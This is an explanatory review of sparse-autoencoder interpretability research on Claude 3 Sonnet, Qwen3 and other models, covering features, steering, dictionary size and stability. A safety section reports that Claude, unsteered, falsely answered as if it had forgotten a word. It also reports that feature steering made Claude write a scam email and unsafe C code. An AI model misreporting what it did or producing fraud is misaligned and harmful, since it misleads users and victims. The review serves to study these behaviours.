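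Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and the researchers applied the same dictionary to its activations on images. Some features are active on almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Among the remaining features, the Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first for a picture of the bridge. The next two respond to places and phone numbers in San Francisco, and the fourth to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. The researchers chose the images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so these results show that features can generalize from text to images but not how reliably they do.

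Several overlapping features represent the Golden Gate Bridge, as with Arabic in the one-layer model. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features include one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of particular bridges and one for famous landmarks.

The researchers then steered the model by setting the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

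### A feature for errors in code

The bridge is a specific but simple concept. To look for features that reflect deeper understanding, the team turned to computer programs, where correctness can be judged exactly. In one test, a short Python function takes two inputs called "left" and "right" but tries to return "left + rihgt". One feature in the 1M dictionary was active almost continuously on the misspelled name.

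To test whether this was a feature for Python or for spelling mistakes, the researchers varied the example. The feature was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two quite different languages, but not on "rihgt" in English walking directions. It did respond to correctly spelled code that divides by zero, and to a function call with instructions to repeat a message minus one times. Other examples that activated it included array overflows, attempts to add text to a number, and false assertions such as 1 == 2.

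The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad range of programming errors, although they suspected that many other features represent errors too. It was also the only clear example they had found of an abstract code feature that spans many languages. Features for basic Python syntax carried over partly to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a more distant one.

Steering worked in both directions. When the feature was set to three times its maximum, Claude responded to a correct addition function with an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. At minus five times the maximum, it responded to the faulty function with 3, the answer the function would have given without the mistake. When the researchers also added `>>>`, the symbol that marks a new line of Python input, Claude rewrote the function correctly. This last result depended on details of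 the prompt.

The encoder can only produce activations of zero or more, so a negative setting does more than turn the feature off. It pushes the residual stream in a direction that the feature never does on its own. The experiment shows that later layers use movement along this direction as information about whether code is faulty, but it doesn't show that the feature's ordinary activity normally causes Claude to detect a bug.

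### A feature for addition

Another feature in the 1M dictionary is active on the names of functions that add numbers. If a program defines a function "bar" as x + y, the feature is active on later uses of "bar", but not if the definition is x * y.

The researchers made the task harder by having "bar" call one of two other functions, "foo", which adds, or "goo", which multiplies. The addition feature is active on "bar" when it calls "foo" but not when it calls "goo". Both versions of the program contain the same definitions of "foo" and "goo", so the presence of a plus sign can't explain the difference. The feature's activity depends on which function "bar" calls and on what that function does.

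The feature also appears to help Claude work out what a program returns. When the researchers asked Claude for the result of a program that used addition, the feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the output. They then set it to five times its maximum on a program that contained only multiplication. For inputs of 1 and 2, Claude answered 3 instead of its normal, correct answer of 2, and explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs.

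Templeton and colleagues contrasted such features with those of the one-layer model, such as features for "the" in text about a particular subject, which they said reflected very shallow knowledge of the world. The addition feature requires two lookups in sequence, from "bar" to "foo" and then from "foo" to the plus sign. Attention heads in a one-layer transformer read vectors that represent only individual tokens. None of those vectors contains the information that "foo" adds, so the model probably has no general way to complete both lookups.

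### People, feelings and intermediate steps

Bricken and colleagues had found only narrow features for individual people, but Claude's features for Margaret Thatcher, Richard Feynman and Rosalind Franklin are also active on descriptions of them and on relevant history. Features for countries often respond to descriptions of the country as well as its name. There are also features for positions in a list, whatever the list contains.

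The Claude dictionaries also contain features for emotions, of which the one-layer study had found no clear examples. The team showed that one of these features contributes to a prediction. They gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared the logits for "sad" and "happy". Two features raised the logit for "sad" relative to "happy" the most. One represents the wish to be alone and activates on the word "alone". The other represents sadness and activates on "John feels", before the model has produced any word for an emotion.

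To find these features, the researchers used attribution, a quick estimate of how the output would change if a feature's activation were set to zero. The estimate is the feature's activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Ablation measures the actual effect by setting the activation to zero, but the model has to run again for every active feature at every position.

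The researchers also tested a prompt that requires more steps, "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct answer is Sacramento. They compared its logit with that of Albany, the model's most likely wrong answer among single-token capitals. The five features with the largest ablation effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. The prompt does not mention California, Los Angeles or the Lakers, so the model supplied these intermediate facts itself.

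However, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation, and the California feature 97th. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were also in the top ten by attribution, but only three were in the top ten by activation. Someone who reads only the most active features on a prompt could therefore miss most of the features that matter to the answer.

When the team asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still mattered most, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. This suggests that the method identifies the features needed to answer a particular question, not just those related to its subject. The team described the example as somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts they found mostly features tied to the input or the output, possibly because the intermediate steps happened in layers they did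 not study. The one-layer model has too few layers for such intermediate steps.

### The comparison with neurons

The residual stream contains the output of every earlier MLP, so a feature found there might simply repeat the activity of one neuron, which researchers could read without a dictionary. To test this, Templeton and colleagues took a random subset of features from the 1M dictionary and compared the activity of each with that of every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The researchers also read examples for a random set of features and their most correlated neurons, and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

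A correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron's activity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the feature's activity. This is far too little for the neuron to replace the feature, but in a large sample it is more than chance would produce, so the two are weakly related. The other 18% of features have a closer match, and some may follow single neurons.

For comparison, the closest neurons to the base64 and Hebrew features in the one-layer model had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.1. But the one-layer search had 512 candidates, while the Claude search covered half of a large model. Searching more candidates tends to produce a closer best match, so these figures do not show that features are further from neurons in small models.

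A feature that differs from every neuron may be no easier to understand, so the team also used Claude 3 Opus to run automated interpretability on 100 random features and 100 random neurons. The features scored significantly higher. Features also received higher specificity ratings than neurons in the preceding layer. The researchers read through a sample of 50 features and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. These random samples are better evidence about the typical feature than the bridge and addition features, which the team selected for display.

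### How strong the steering had to be

Setting the Arabic feature to its highest observed strength had been enough to steer the one-layer model. With Claude, Templeton and colleagues usually had to go beyond the observed range to get interesting results. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's observed maximum, applied to every token. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

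The researchers suspected that steering with one feature takes such a strong push because the feature normally occurs with related ones, which steering leaves unchanged. If so, a steered model is in a state that ordinary text would rarely or never produce. The outputs still show that a feature's direction affects later layers in the way its name suggests, which is striking because the researchers named the features only from the text that activates them. As with the Arabic feature, ablations such as those in the Kobe Bryant example come closer to testing a feature's normal role.

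The team also tested whether a simpler method could steer the model as well as features do. For each of seven concepts, they took the average activations on one or two texts with the concept, subtracted the average on one or two texts without it, and steered with the resulting direction. This worked as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement. For the other five concepts, including secrecy, flattery and code errors, only the feature produced a useful change.

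The comparison favours features because the researchers chose cases where feature steering was already known to work. They also tuned the strength of the simpler directions by hand, and noted that directions built from more examples might match or outperform features. They expected a dictionary to be useful mainly because it can reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for.

### Features related to safety

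Some features in the dictionaries represent concepts related to ways a model could cause harm, such as security flaws, scam emails, biological weapons, flattery, deception and the pursuit of power. Steering with several of these changed Claude's behaviour in the expected way. With the unsafe-code feature set to five times its maximum, Claude wrote a C program that allocated one byte too few for a string and never freed the memory. Without steering, it allocated and freed the memory correctly. With the scam-email feature set to ten times its maximum, it wrote a fraudulent request for money, which it otherwise refused to do.

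In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. The transformer design does not allow this, but Claude, without any steering, replied as if it had complied. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. A feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

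Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of such features. A model can represent the concept of lying without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so in practice. Its training text contains many stories of betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and it has to represent these concepts to predict that text. A feature for deception can therefore be active when Claude processes a spy novel.

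The same caution applies to features about the model itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for robots, ghosts and people who give an insincere "I'm fine". The model might use a feature for emotions when it tells someone that it has no emotions. The researchers thought that asking when these features are active was more useful than asking whether they exist. They also stressed that they had not shown any of the features to be useful for making models safer.

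### Differences other than model size

The two Anthropic studies differ in many ways besides the number of parameters, so comparing them doesn't establish that larger language models have more abstract features.

| | One-layer study | Claude 3 Sonnet study |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 512 MLP neurons | Residual stream, width not published |
| Position in the model | Just before the output | Halfway through |
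| Depth | One layer | Many layers, number not published |
| Inputs | Text | Text and images |
| Fine-tuning | None | Further training as an assistant |
| Dictionary sizes | 512 to 131,072, mainly 4,096 | 1,048,576 to 33,554,432 |
| Data for the dictionaries | 8 billion activation vectors from the Pile | Text similar to Claude's general training data |
| Choice of example features | Concepts that simple detectors can identify | Targeted searches, including one for sophisticated features |
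| Test of specificity | Detectors based on characters | Ratings by Claude 3 Opus |
| Steering strength | Highest observed activation | Usually up to ten times that |

The two studies' dictionaries differ too much in size to support a firm conclusion about specific concepts. The smallest Claude dictionary is eight times as large as the largest one-layer dictionary and 256 times as large as the main one. The Claude dictionaries have features for Rwanda and Rosalind Franklin, but a Claude dictionary with only 4,096 features might also contain mostly common concepts. The studies share no dictionary size, so their results can't test this. Larger dictionaries for the same Claude model cover more and rarer concepts, so at least part of the difference in specificity probably comes from dictionary size.

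The abstract features are harder to explain by dictionary size, because both the code-error feature and the addition feature come from the smallest Claude dictionary. But we can't attribute them to parameter count from this comparison, because Claude is also deeper, and following a chain of definitions requires several layers, however wide each one is. The dictionary's position also matters. The one-layer dictionary describes the last activations before the output, where features are bound to resemble next-token predictions, whereas in Claude, half of the layers still process the features before the model makes its prediction. Liu and Deng's results for Llama-3.1-8B show that the kind of feature a dictionary finds can change with depth within a single model.

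Differences in input and training affect a model's features separately. A text-only model of any size cannot have a feature that responds to pictures of a bridge. Fine-tuning probably didn't produce the bridge and addition features, since the method also worked on the model before fine-tuning and the dictionaries were not trained on assistant conversations. Fine-tuning could matter more for features that concern Claude's role as an assistant. One of these is active in many kinds of conversation, and when the researchers set it to minus two times its maximum, Claude answered "Who are you?" by saying it was a person.

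The examples also can't show whether abstract features are more common in one model than the other, because the researchers chose them differently. They displayed features of the one-layer model that were easy to check, but searched millions of Claude's features specifically for signs of sophistication, using suitable prompts and automatically written descriptions. The one-layer dictionaries might contain features somewhat more abstract than those displayed, which nobody looked for, and most of Claude's features might be as simple as those for punctuation. The random samples in the two studies don't settle this, because the researchers used them to measure how interpretable the features were, not how abstract.

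These differences limit what can be concluded about the cause, but they don't undermine the evidence that the method works on a production-scale model, or that Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction that follows addition through a chain of functions. A fairer test would be to train dictionaries of the same size, on the same text and at matching positions, for language models that differ only in scale.

### Open collections of dictionaries

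Outside researchers cannot run such a test on Claude 3 Sonnet because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. The same is true of GPT-4, for which OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features. Researchers can use open models instead, but training dictionaries for every layer takes a lot of compute, so several groups have published collections of dictionaries that are already trained.

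The first large collection was Gemma Scope, which covers all layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Llama Scope did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. More recently, Gemma Scope 2 has extended the approach to further models, and Qwen-Scope (2026) has extended it to Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology, also describe their own dictionaries for the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which they promised to release in the months after publication.

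For the two smaller models, the collection has dictionaries for the attention head output, the MLP output, and the residual stream in every layer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it covers only the residual stream of the first nine layers. All the models are fine-tuned. The dictionaries use the JumpReLU design and were trained on a 10-billion-token sample of educational web pages, which is narrower than the general text used for Claude's dictionaries.

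The "millions" of features in the title are spread over many dictionaries. For Qwen3-1.7B, the team trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The model has 28 layers, so a full set of the larger dictionaries, with three per layer, contains about 5.5 million features. Each of these larger dictionaries has only a sixteenth as many features as the smallest Claude dictionary. Adding up features across layers counts some concepts many times, because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next. The total is a poor measure of how rare a concept can be and still have its own feature.

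Within a single language model, Qwen3-1.7B, reconstruction quality varied considerably with the kind of activation and the layer. He and colleagues replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how well it still predicted text. Reconstructions of the residual stream and the MLP output preserved its predictions better than those of the attention output. The residual stream and MLP reconstructions worked very well in the first two layers, much less well in the next three, and gradually better again after that. The one-layer and Claude studies used different kinds of activations at different depths, and these differences alone could account for part of any gap between their scores.

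For attention outputs, the dictionaries of 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those of 16,000 with the same number of active features per token. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionaries may split stable features into narrower, less consistent ones, but they did not test this directly. Allowing more active features per token generally helped preserve the model's predictions but had only a limited effect on explained variance.

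The team also used the collection to steer models towards refusing requests. They paired a request for instructions on breaking into a computer system with a refusal, then looked for features that were often and strongly active on the refusal's words. Strengthening selected features made the models more likely to refuse. They aimed to produce refusals whether or not a request was harmful, so the experiment tests control over the model rather than the model's judgement. They scored replies simply, counting any that contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a refusal.

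The collection removes several confounds present in the two Anthropic studies. Its models belong to one family, and its dictionaries share a design, a source of text and most training settings. The two smaller models can be compared at any depth. Comparison with the largest is more limited because its dictionaries cover only the first nine layers, well short of the middle, where Anthropic's researchers looked for abstract concepts in Claude.

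## Dictionary size and the frequency of concepts

A small dictionary will contain mostly common concepts, even if the language model under study knows a great many rare ones. This follows from the loss that training minimizes, which is an average over tokens. Suppose a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength s, and its direction is at right angles to all others. A dictionary with no feature for it leaves a squared error of s² on each of those tokens. With a feature, the L1 penalty makes the best strength s − λ/2, and the loss on each of those tokens falls to λs − λ²/4. Averaged over all tokens, the feature lowers the loss by

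p (s − λ/2)²

With s = 2 and λ = 0.4, as in the earlier example of shrinkage, the loss falls by 3.24p. A concept that appears on one token in a thousand lowers the loss by 0.00324, and an equally strong concept that appears on one token in a million lowers it by a thousandth of that. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, including the common one gives a lower loss. A rarer concept can lower the loss as much if it is stronger, but one that is ten times rarer must be about three times as strong.

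The autoencoder also learns little about rare concepts, because a feature's encoder weights change only on tokens where the feature is active. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about eight times in the 8 billion activation vectors of the one-layer study. In real models, directions overlap and strengths vary, so the formula is only a rough guide to what a dictionary will contain.

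### Which concepts have a feature

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency with their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. To check whether a concept had a feature, they gave Claude a short prompt that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude described each feature from its activating examples, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept or some part of it. A description of mid-20th-century physicists that gave Feynman as an example would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

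Claude could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the researchers found features in their largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model had learned the others, so either the dictionary lacked features for them or the search missed those features. The search would have missed a feature that ranked sixth on the prompt or had a vague description.

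The team then chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). Each concept had a one-word name with few other common meanings, and the names ranged from common to very rare. To estimate how often each concept appeared, the researchers searched text similar to the dictionaries' training data for its name with a space on either side. The count is rough because it includes the verb "lead" among mentions of the metal and misses names followed by a comma.

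Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a feature, while those that appear rarely or not at all had none. The other categories followed the same pattern with a similar cut-off, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. For each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive features.

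| Dictionary | Alive features | 1 / alive features, as occurrences per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34M | 12 million | 83 |

The measured thresholds are slightly lower than the figures in the last column. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. Dead features therefore don't help a dictionary represent rarer concepts. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 12 times as many alive ones, and its threshold is about 12 times lower.

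Templeton and colleagues speculated that the pattern might be connected to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary learns concepts roughly in order of frequency, the law would explain why doubling the number of alive features halves the threshold. It would not explain why the threshold is so close to 1 divided by that number, because the threshold also depends on how frequent the most common concept is.

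By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If training must also encounter each concept a fixed number of times, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with both, so it would rise with the square of the number of features. Increasing the number of alive features from 12 million to a billion, a factor of about 83, would therefore take about 7,000 times the compute if the share of dead features stays the same.

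### Extending the rule to the one-layer dictionary

The main one-layer dictionary has 4,096 features, of which 3,928 are alive. The rule would put its threshold at about one token in 3,900 (255,000 per billion), which is about 3,000 times the threshold for the largest Claude dictionary. This is an extrapolation, because even the smallest Claude dictionary tested has about 260 times as many alive features, and the Claude dictionaries describe a different kind of activation in a different language model.

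Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the one-layer study, about five times the extrapolated threshold, so the rule correctly predicts a feature for it. The "pone" feature for journal citations is active on 0.02% of tokens, close to the point where the rule gives even odds. Neither case tests the rule well, since Bricken and colleagues reported these concepts because they had features. A proper test would start from a list of concepts chosen without regard to the dictionary, as in the Claude test. The units also differ, because the 0.13% figure covers every token written in a script, while the Claude test used the frequencies of single words.

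If the rule also holds for a Claude dictionary of 4,096 features, that dictionary would almost certainly have no feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the model contains a good deal of information about it.

### What a missing feature means

The Claude dictionaries' training text resembled Claude's own training text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other, and the test can't show which frequency matters. If the frequency in the dictionary's training text matters, researchers could find rare concepts by choosing text that contains more of them. If the frequency in the language model's training text matters, the model may represent rare concepts too weakly for any dictionary to find them.

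Ghosh and colleagues varied the sample used to train the dictionary while keeping the language model fixed. They compared random samples of activation vectors with samples of vectors chosen to differ from each other as much as possible, which gives more weight to unusual activations. With the same number of vectors, reconstructions from dictionaries trained on random samples better preserved the language model's predictions. The more varied samples led to higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons. The study did not record which concepts gained or lost features.

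Several features together may also express a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. The boroughs without features may be represented in a similar way. Their absence from the list of features makes them harder for a researcher to find, but it doesn't show that the reconstruction has lost them.

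### How broad features split

Larger dictionaries add rare concepts and also replace broad features with several narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. For the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 features has a single base64 feature, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 features has three base64 features that together cover about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 has many more.

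Of the three features, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They affect the model's predictions in nearly the same way, except that the digit feature raises the probability of further digits much less. This is because the tokenizer joins adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is rarely followed by another digit.

The remaining feature was harder to explain. One clue was that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the feature's top examples and found ordinary readable text, unlike in the top examples of the other two features. The language model therefore distinguishes between kinds of base64 string. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, and the smaller dictionary does not show it.

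Splitting can also make a feature's effects more specific. In the 512-feature dictionary, the feature for "the" in mathematics promotes general words such as "theorem". In the 16,384-feature dictionary, a narrower version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge" and "Lagrangian". Some narrower features combine parts of several broader ones, so the features do not form a simple tree.

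In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also have a nearby group of earthquake features. The researchers found nothing related among the nearest features in the 1M dictionary, so the earthquake features are new concepts rather than parts of an old feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for telling new features from split ones. The method adds a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one for the same language model and measures the change in reconstruction error. A fall in error means the feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes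 it twice.

Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the team used the similarity between feature directions as a shortcut. In GPT-2, a cosine similarity of 0.7 separated the two cases reasonably well. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary of 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary was missing information about the phrase, not just describing it more coarsely.

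Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, often in tight clusters of similar directions, and that smaller dictionaries return a less specific summary of those features. On this view, dictionary size matters less than one might think, because a small dictionary's summary is still accurate.

### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical theory. They assume that a language model's representation f(x) of a text x is a sum of a few basic features, which they call atoms:

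f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

Atom i, one of M, has a direction, the vector aᵢ, and a strength, zᵢ(x), which is never negative. At most K of the strengths are above zero for any text. The theory also requires that two different sets of strengths, each using at most K atoms, never produce nearly the same vector. The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees breaks this condition if all three can be active at once.

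The main theorem also assumes that exactly K atoms are active in each text, that their strengths vary over a full range of combinations, and that every atom appears without any given other atom at least some fixed share of the time. If two atoms always occurred together, no method could tell them apart. The learned dictionary has m features, uses at most K of them per text, and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

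Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. The combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the first m is

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

According to the theorem, which has a computer-checked proof, the dictionary recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on how closely the learned feature must match the atom, but not on m or M. A dictionary "recovers" an atom if one of its learned features points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same texts. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms meet the condition, so a larger dictionary recovers them in addition to the common ones. Peng and colleagues call this the recovery principle.

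An analogy helps explain why a dictionary would learn atoms, or features for single concepts, rather than features for combinations. Suppose someone with a very small vocabulary often sees a tree beside a pavement. A single word for the pair would keep descriptions short at first, but describing a tree on its own would then take that word plus another meaning "no pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" need no more vocabulary and give a shorter description of the tree alone.

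The theorem's guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the square root of m. Even if C were 1, a dictionary of 4,096 features would be guaranteed to recover only about 64 atoms. Under Zipf's law, where frequency is inversely proportional to rank, the combined frequency of the rare atoms shrinks so slowly that the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary covers a large share of all atoms. So if Zipf's law causes the threshold in Claude, the theorem does not explain it. In simulations with known atoms, trained dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

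A separate theorem covers hierarchies, in which a narrow atom is active only when a broader one is, as with "cat" and "pet". Large enough dictionaries should still learn features that match both. Together, the theorems lead to three predictions:

- Many features in a small dictionary also appear in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share features for concepts that are common in both.
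- A sufficiently large dictionary has features for a broad concept and for the narrower concepts within it.

### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which search engines and similar tools can compare with the vectors of other texts. The team trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on vectors for about 90 million texts. They allowed 32 active features per text in the smallest dictionaries and 128 in the largest.

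To test persistence, they looked for features in each dictionary that matched a feature in every larger one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 72.6% of the features for Gemini and 69.4% of those for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Features that were active on more texts were more likely to persist, especially in the larger dictionaries. When they allowed 128 active features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries, the shares fell to 58.7% and 63.6%, so the result depends partly on that setting.

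To test the prediction about data, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five collections of texts, including one drawn from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of features had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. Directions from principal component analysis matched much less often, with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similarity between the collections does not fully explain the overlap.

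Features that were common in both collections were much more likely to have a match. Since the embedding model was the same in every case, this suggests that a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text matters, which the Claude test could not establish. Its frequency in the language model's training text may also matter.

The hierarchies grouped words by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. On average, the best features for each level matched their categories most closely in the dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and later returned. For Gemini, the team chose the feature at each size that best identified words beginning with "a", then checked how many words with particular second letters activated it.

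| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

A simple example illustrates the explanation Peng and colleagues propose. Suppose every text about a pet concerns either a cat or a dog. With one feature, the dictionary learns a mixture that is active for both. With two, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but describing a text about a cat then takes two active features instead of one. If the researcher allows too few active features per text, the mixtures remain the better choice however large the dictionary is.

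The team's control experiment supports this. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the temporary loss of the broad features disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active features. They suggested that this also explains why the Claude dictionaries have clusters of related features. For example, the directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio would share a component for San Francisco. Nobody has tested this by training Claude dictionaries with a weaker sparsity penalty.

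An embedding model summarizes a whole text in a single vector, while each vector in Claude's residual stream belongs to one token and helps predict the next token. The results may therefore not hold for residual streams, which Peng and colleagues name as a natural next test.

### Disagreement between random seeds

If a language model contains a fixed set of atoms, dictionaries that differ only in their random seed should find the same ones, at least among the common concepts. Paulo and Belrose found only 42% overlap for Pythia-160M. When they trained nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of dictionaries grew, and the trend suggested that some features would always remain unmatched.

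Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar feature in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it and responded to something unrelated. A researcher who trains one dictionary will therefore miss some meaningful features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

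The recovery principle is consistent with some of this disagreement, because it implies agreement only on common atoms. Paulo and Belrose found that the features shared by all nine dictionaries included the most frequently active ones, while the rarest tended to have no match. But a significant number of unmatched features were active more often than typical shared ones, so frequency alone does not determine which features recur.

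Peng and colleagues also varied the seed for Gemini. The share of features with a match in a dictionary of the same size from another seed was 91.8% with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096, and 54.5% with 32,768. In the original dictionary of 32,768 features, 48.5% had matches in both larger dictionaries, so most of the disagreement between sizes at this scale also appears when only the seed changes. By contrast, nearly all features in the smallest dictionary recur with another seed, but only 59.2% persist in all larger dictionaries, so a reproducible feature can still be a mixture that a larger dictionary splits.

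Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that instability is not inevitable. They prove that two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, if they use exactly k features per example, reconstruct every example perfectly and never produce the same output from two different sets of k feature strengths. The proof also requires suitable data, and for a dictionary of d features it uses k · C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With d = 16 and k = 3, this is 940,800 examples. Far fewer can be enough in practice. With 50,000 artificial examples and the same d and k, TopK dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

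Song and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on real language model activations, after pairing each feature with one in the other dictionary. The 42% from Paulo and Belrose is the share of features above a cut-off. The two results are compatible. For example, the average would also be 0.80 if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest had 0.53. Real dictionaries never reconstruct activations perfectly, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

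The advantage of TopK in the artificial data did not appear in the other studies. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.3% of features were unstable in a dictionary with an L1 penalty and 62 active features per token, compared with 9.8% in a TopK dictionary with 64. The L1 dictionary had a lower explained variance, 0.83 against 0.89. Claude's dictionaries use an L1 penalty, so the TopK results may overstate how much those dictionaries depend on the seed.

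When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their TopK dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. To see why some features might remain unstable, they built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. The directions of 80 were unrestricted, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Individual features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the dictionaries still recovered some of the shared structure.

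Peng and colleagues' theory requires that different sets of strengths give clearly different vectors, and twenty directions in a plane break this condition. If real language models contain similar crowded regions, the theory could hold for most common features and fail inside those regions. The GPT-2 experiments are consistent with this but do not prove that crowding causes every unstable feature.

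### The objection to canonical units

Leask and colleagues question whether a dictionary of any size contains the basic units of a language model. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). By comparing dictionaries of different sizes, they show that small ones are incomplete. A larger dictionary fills some of the gaps, but they argue that its features are often not atomic.

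One argument uses the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each description uses two. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so each description uses only one. The penalty on active features favours the nine combinations, even though they contain no information that the six features lacked. A larger dictionary could therefore look more specific without representing any new concept.

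To look for combinations in a real model, the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features. This second dictionary had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. It split the Einstein feature into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with "E". Given only descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini chose the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

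The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so much of what distinguishes one feature from another may lie outside these components. The Einstein direction could be partly a combination of familiar concepts and partly something specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Claude's. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

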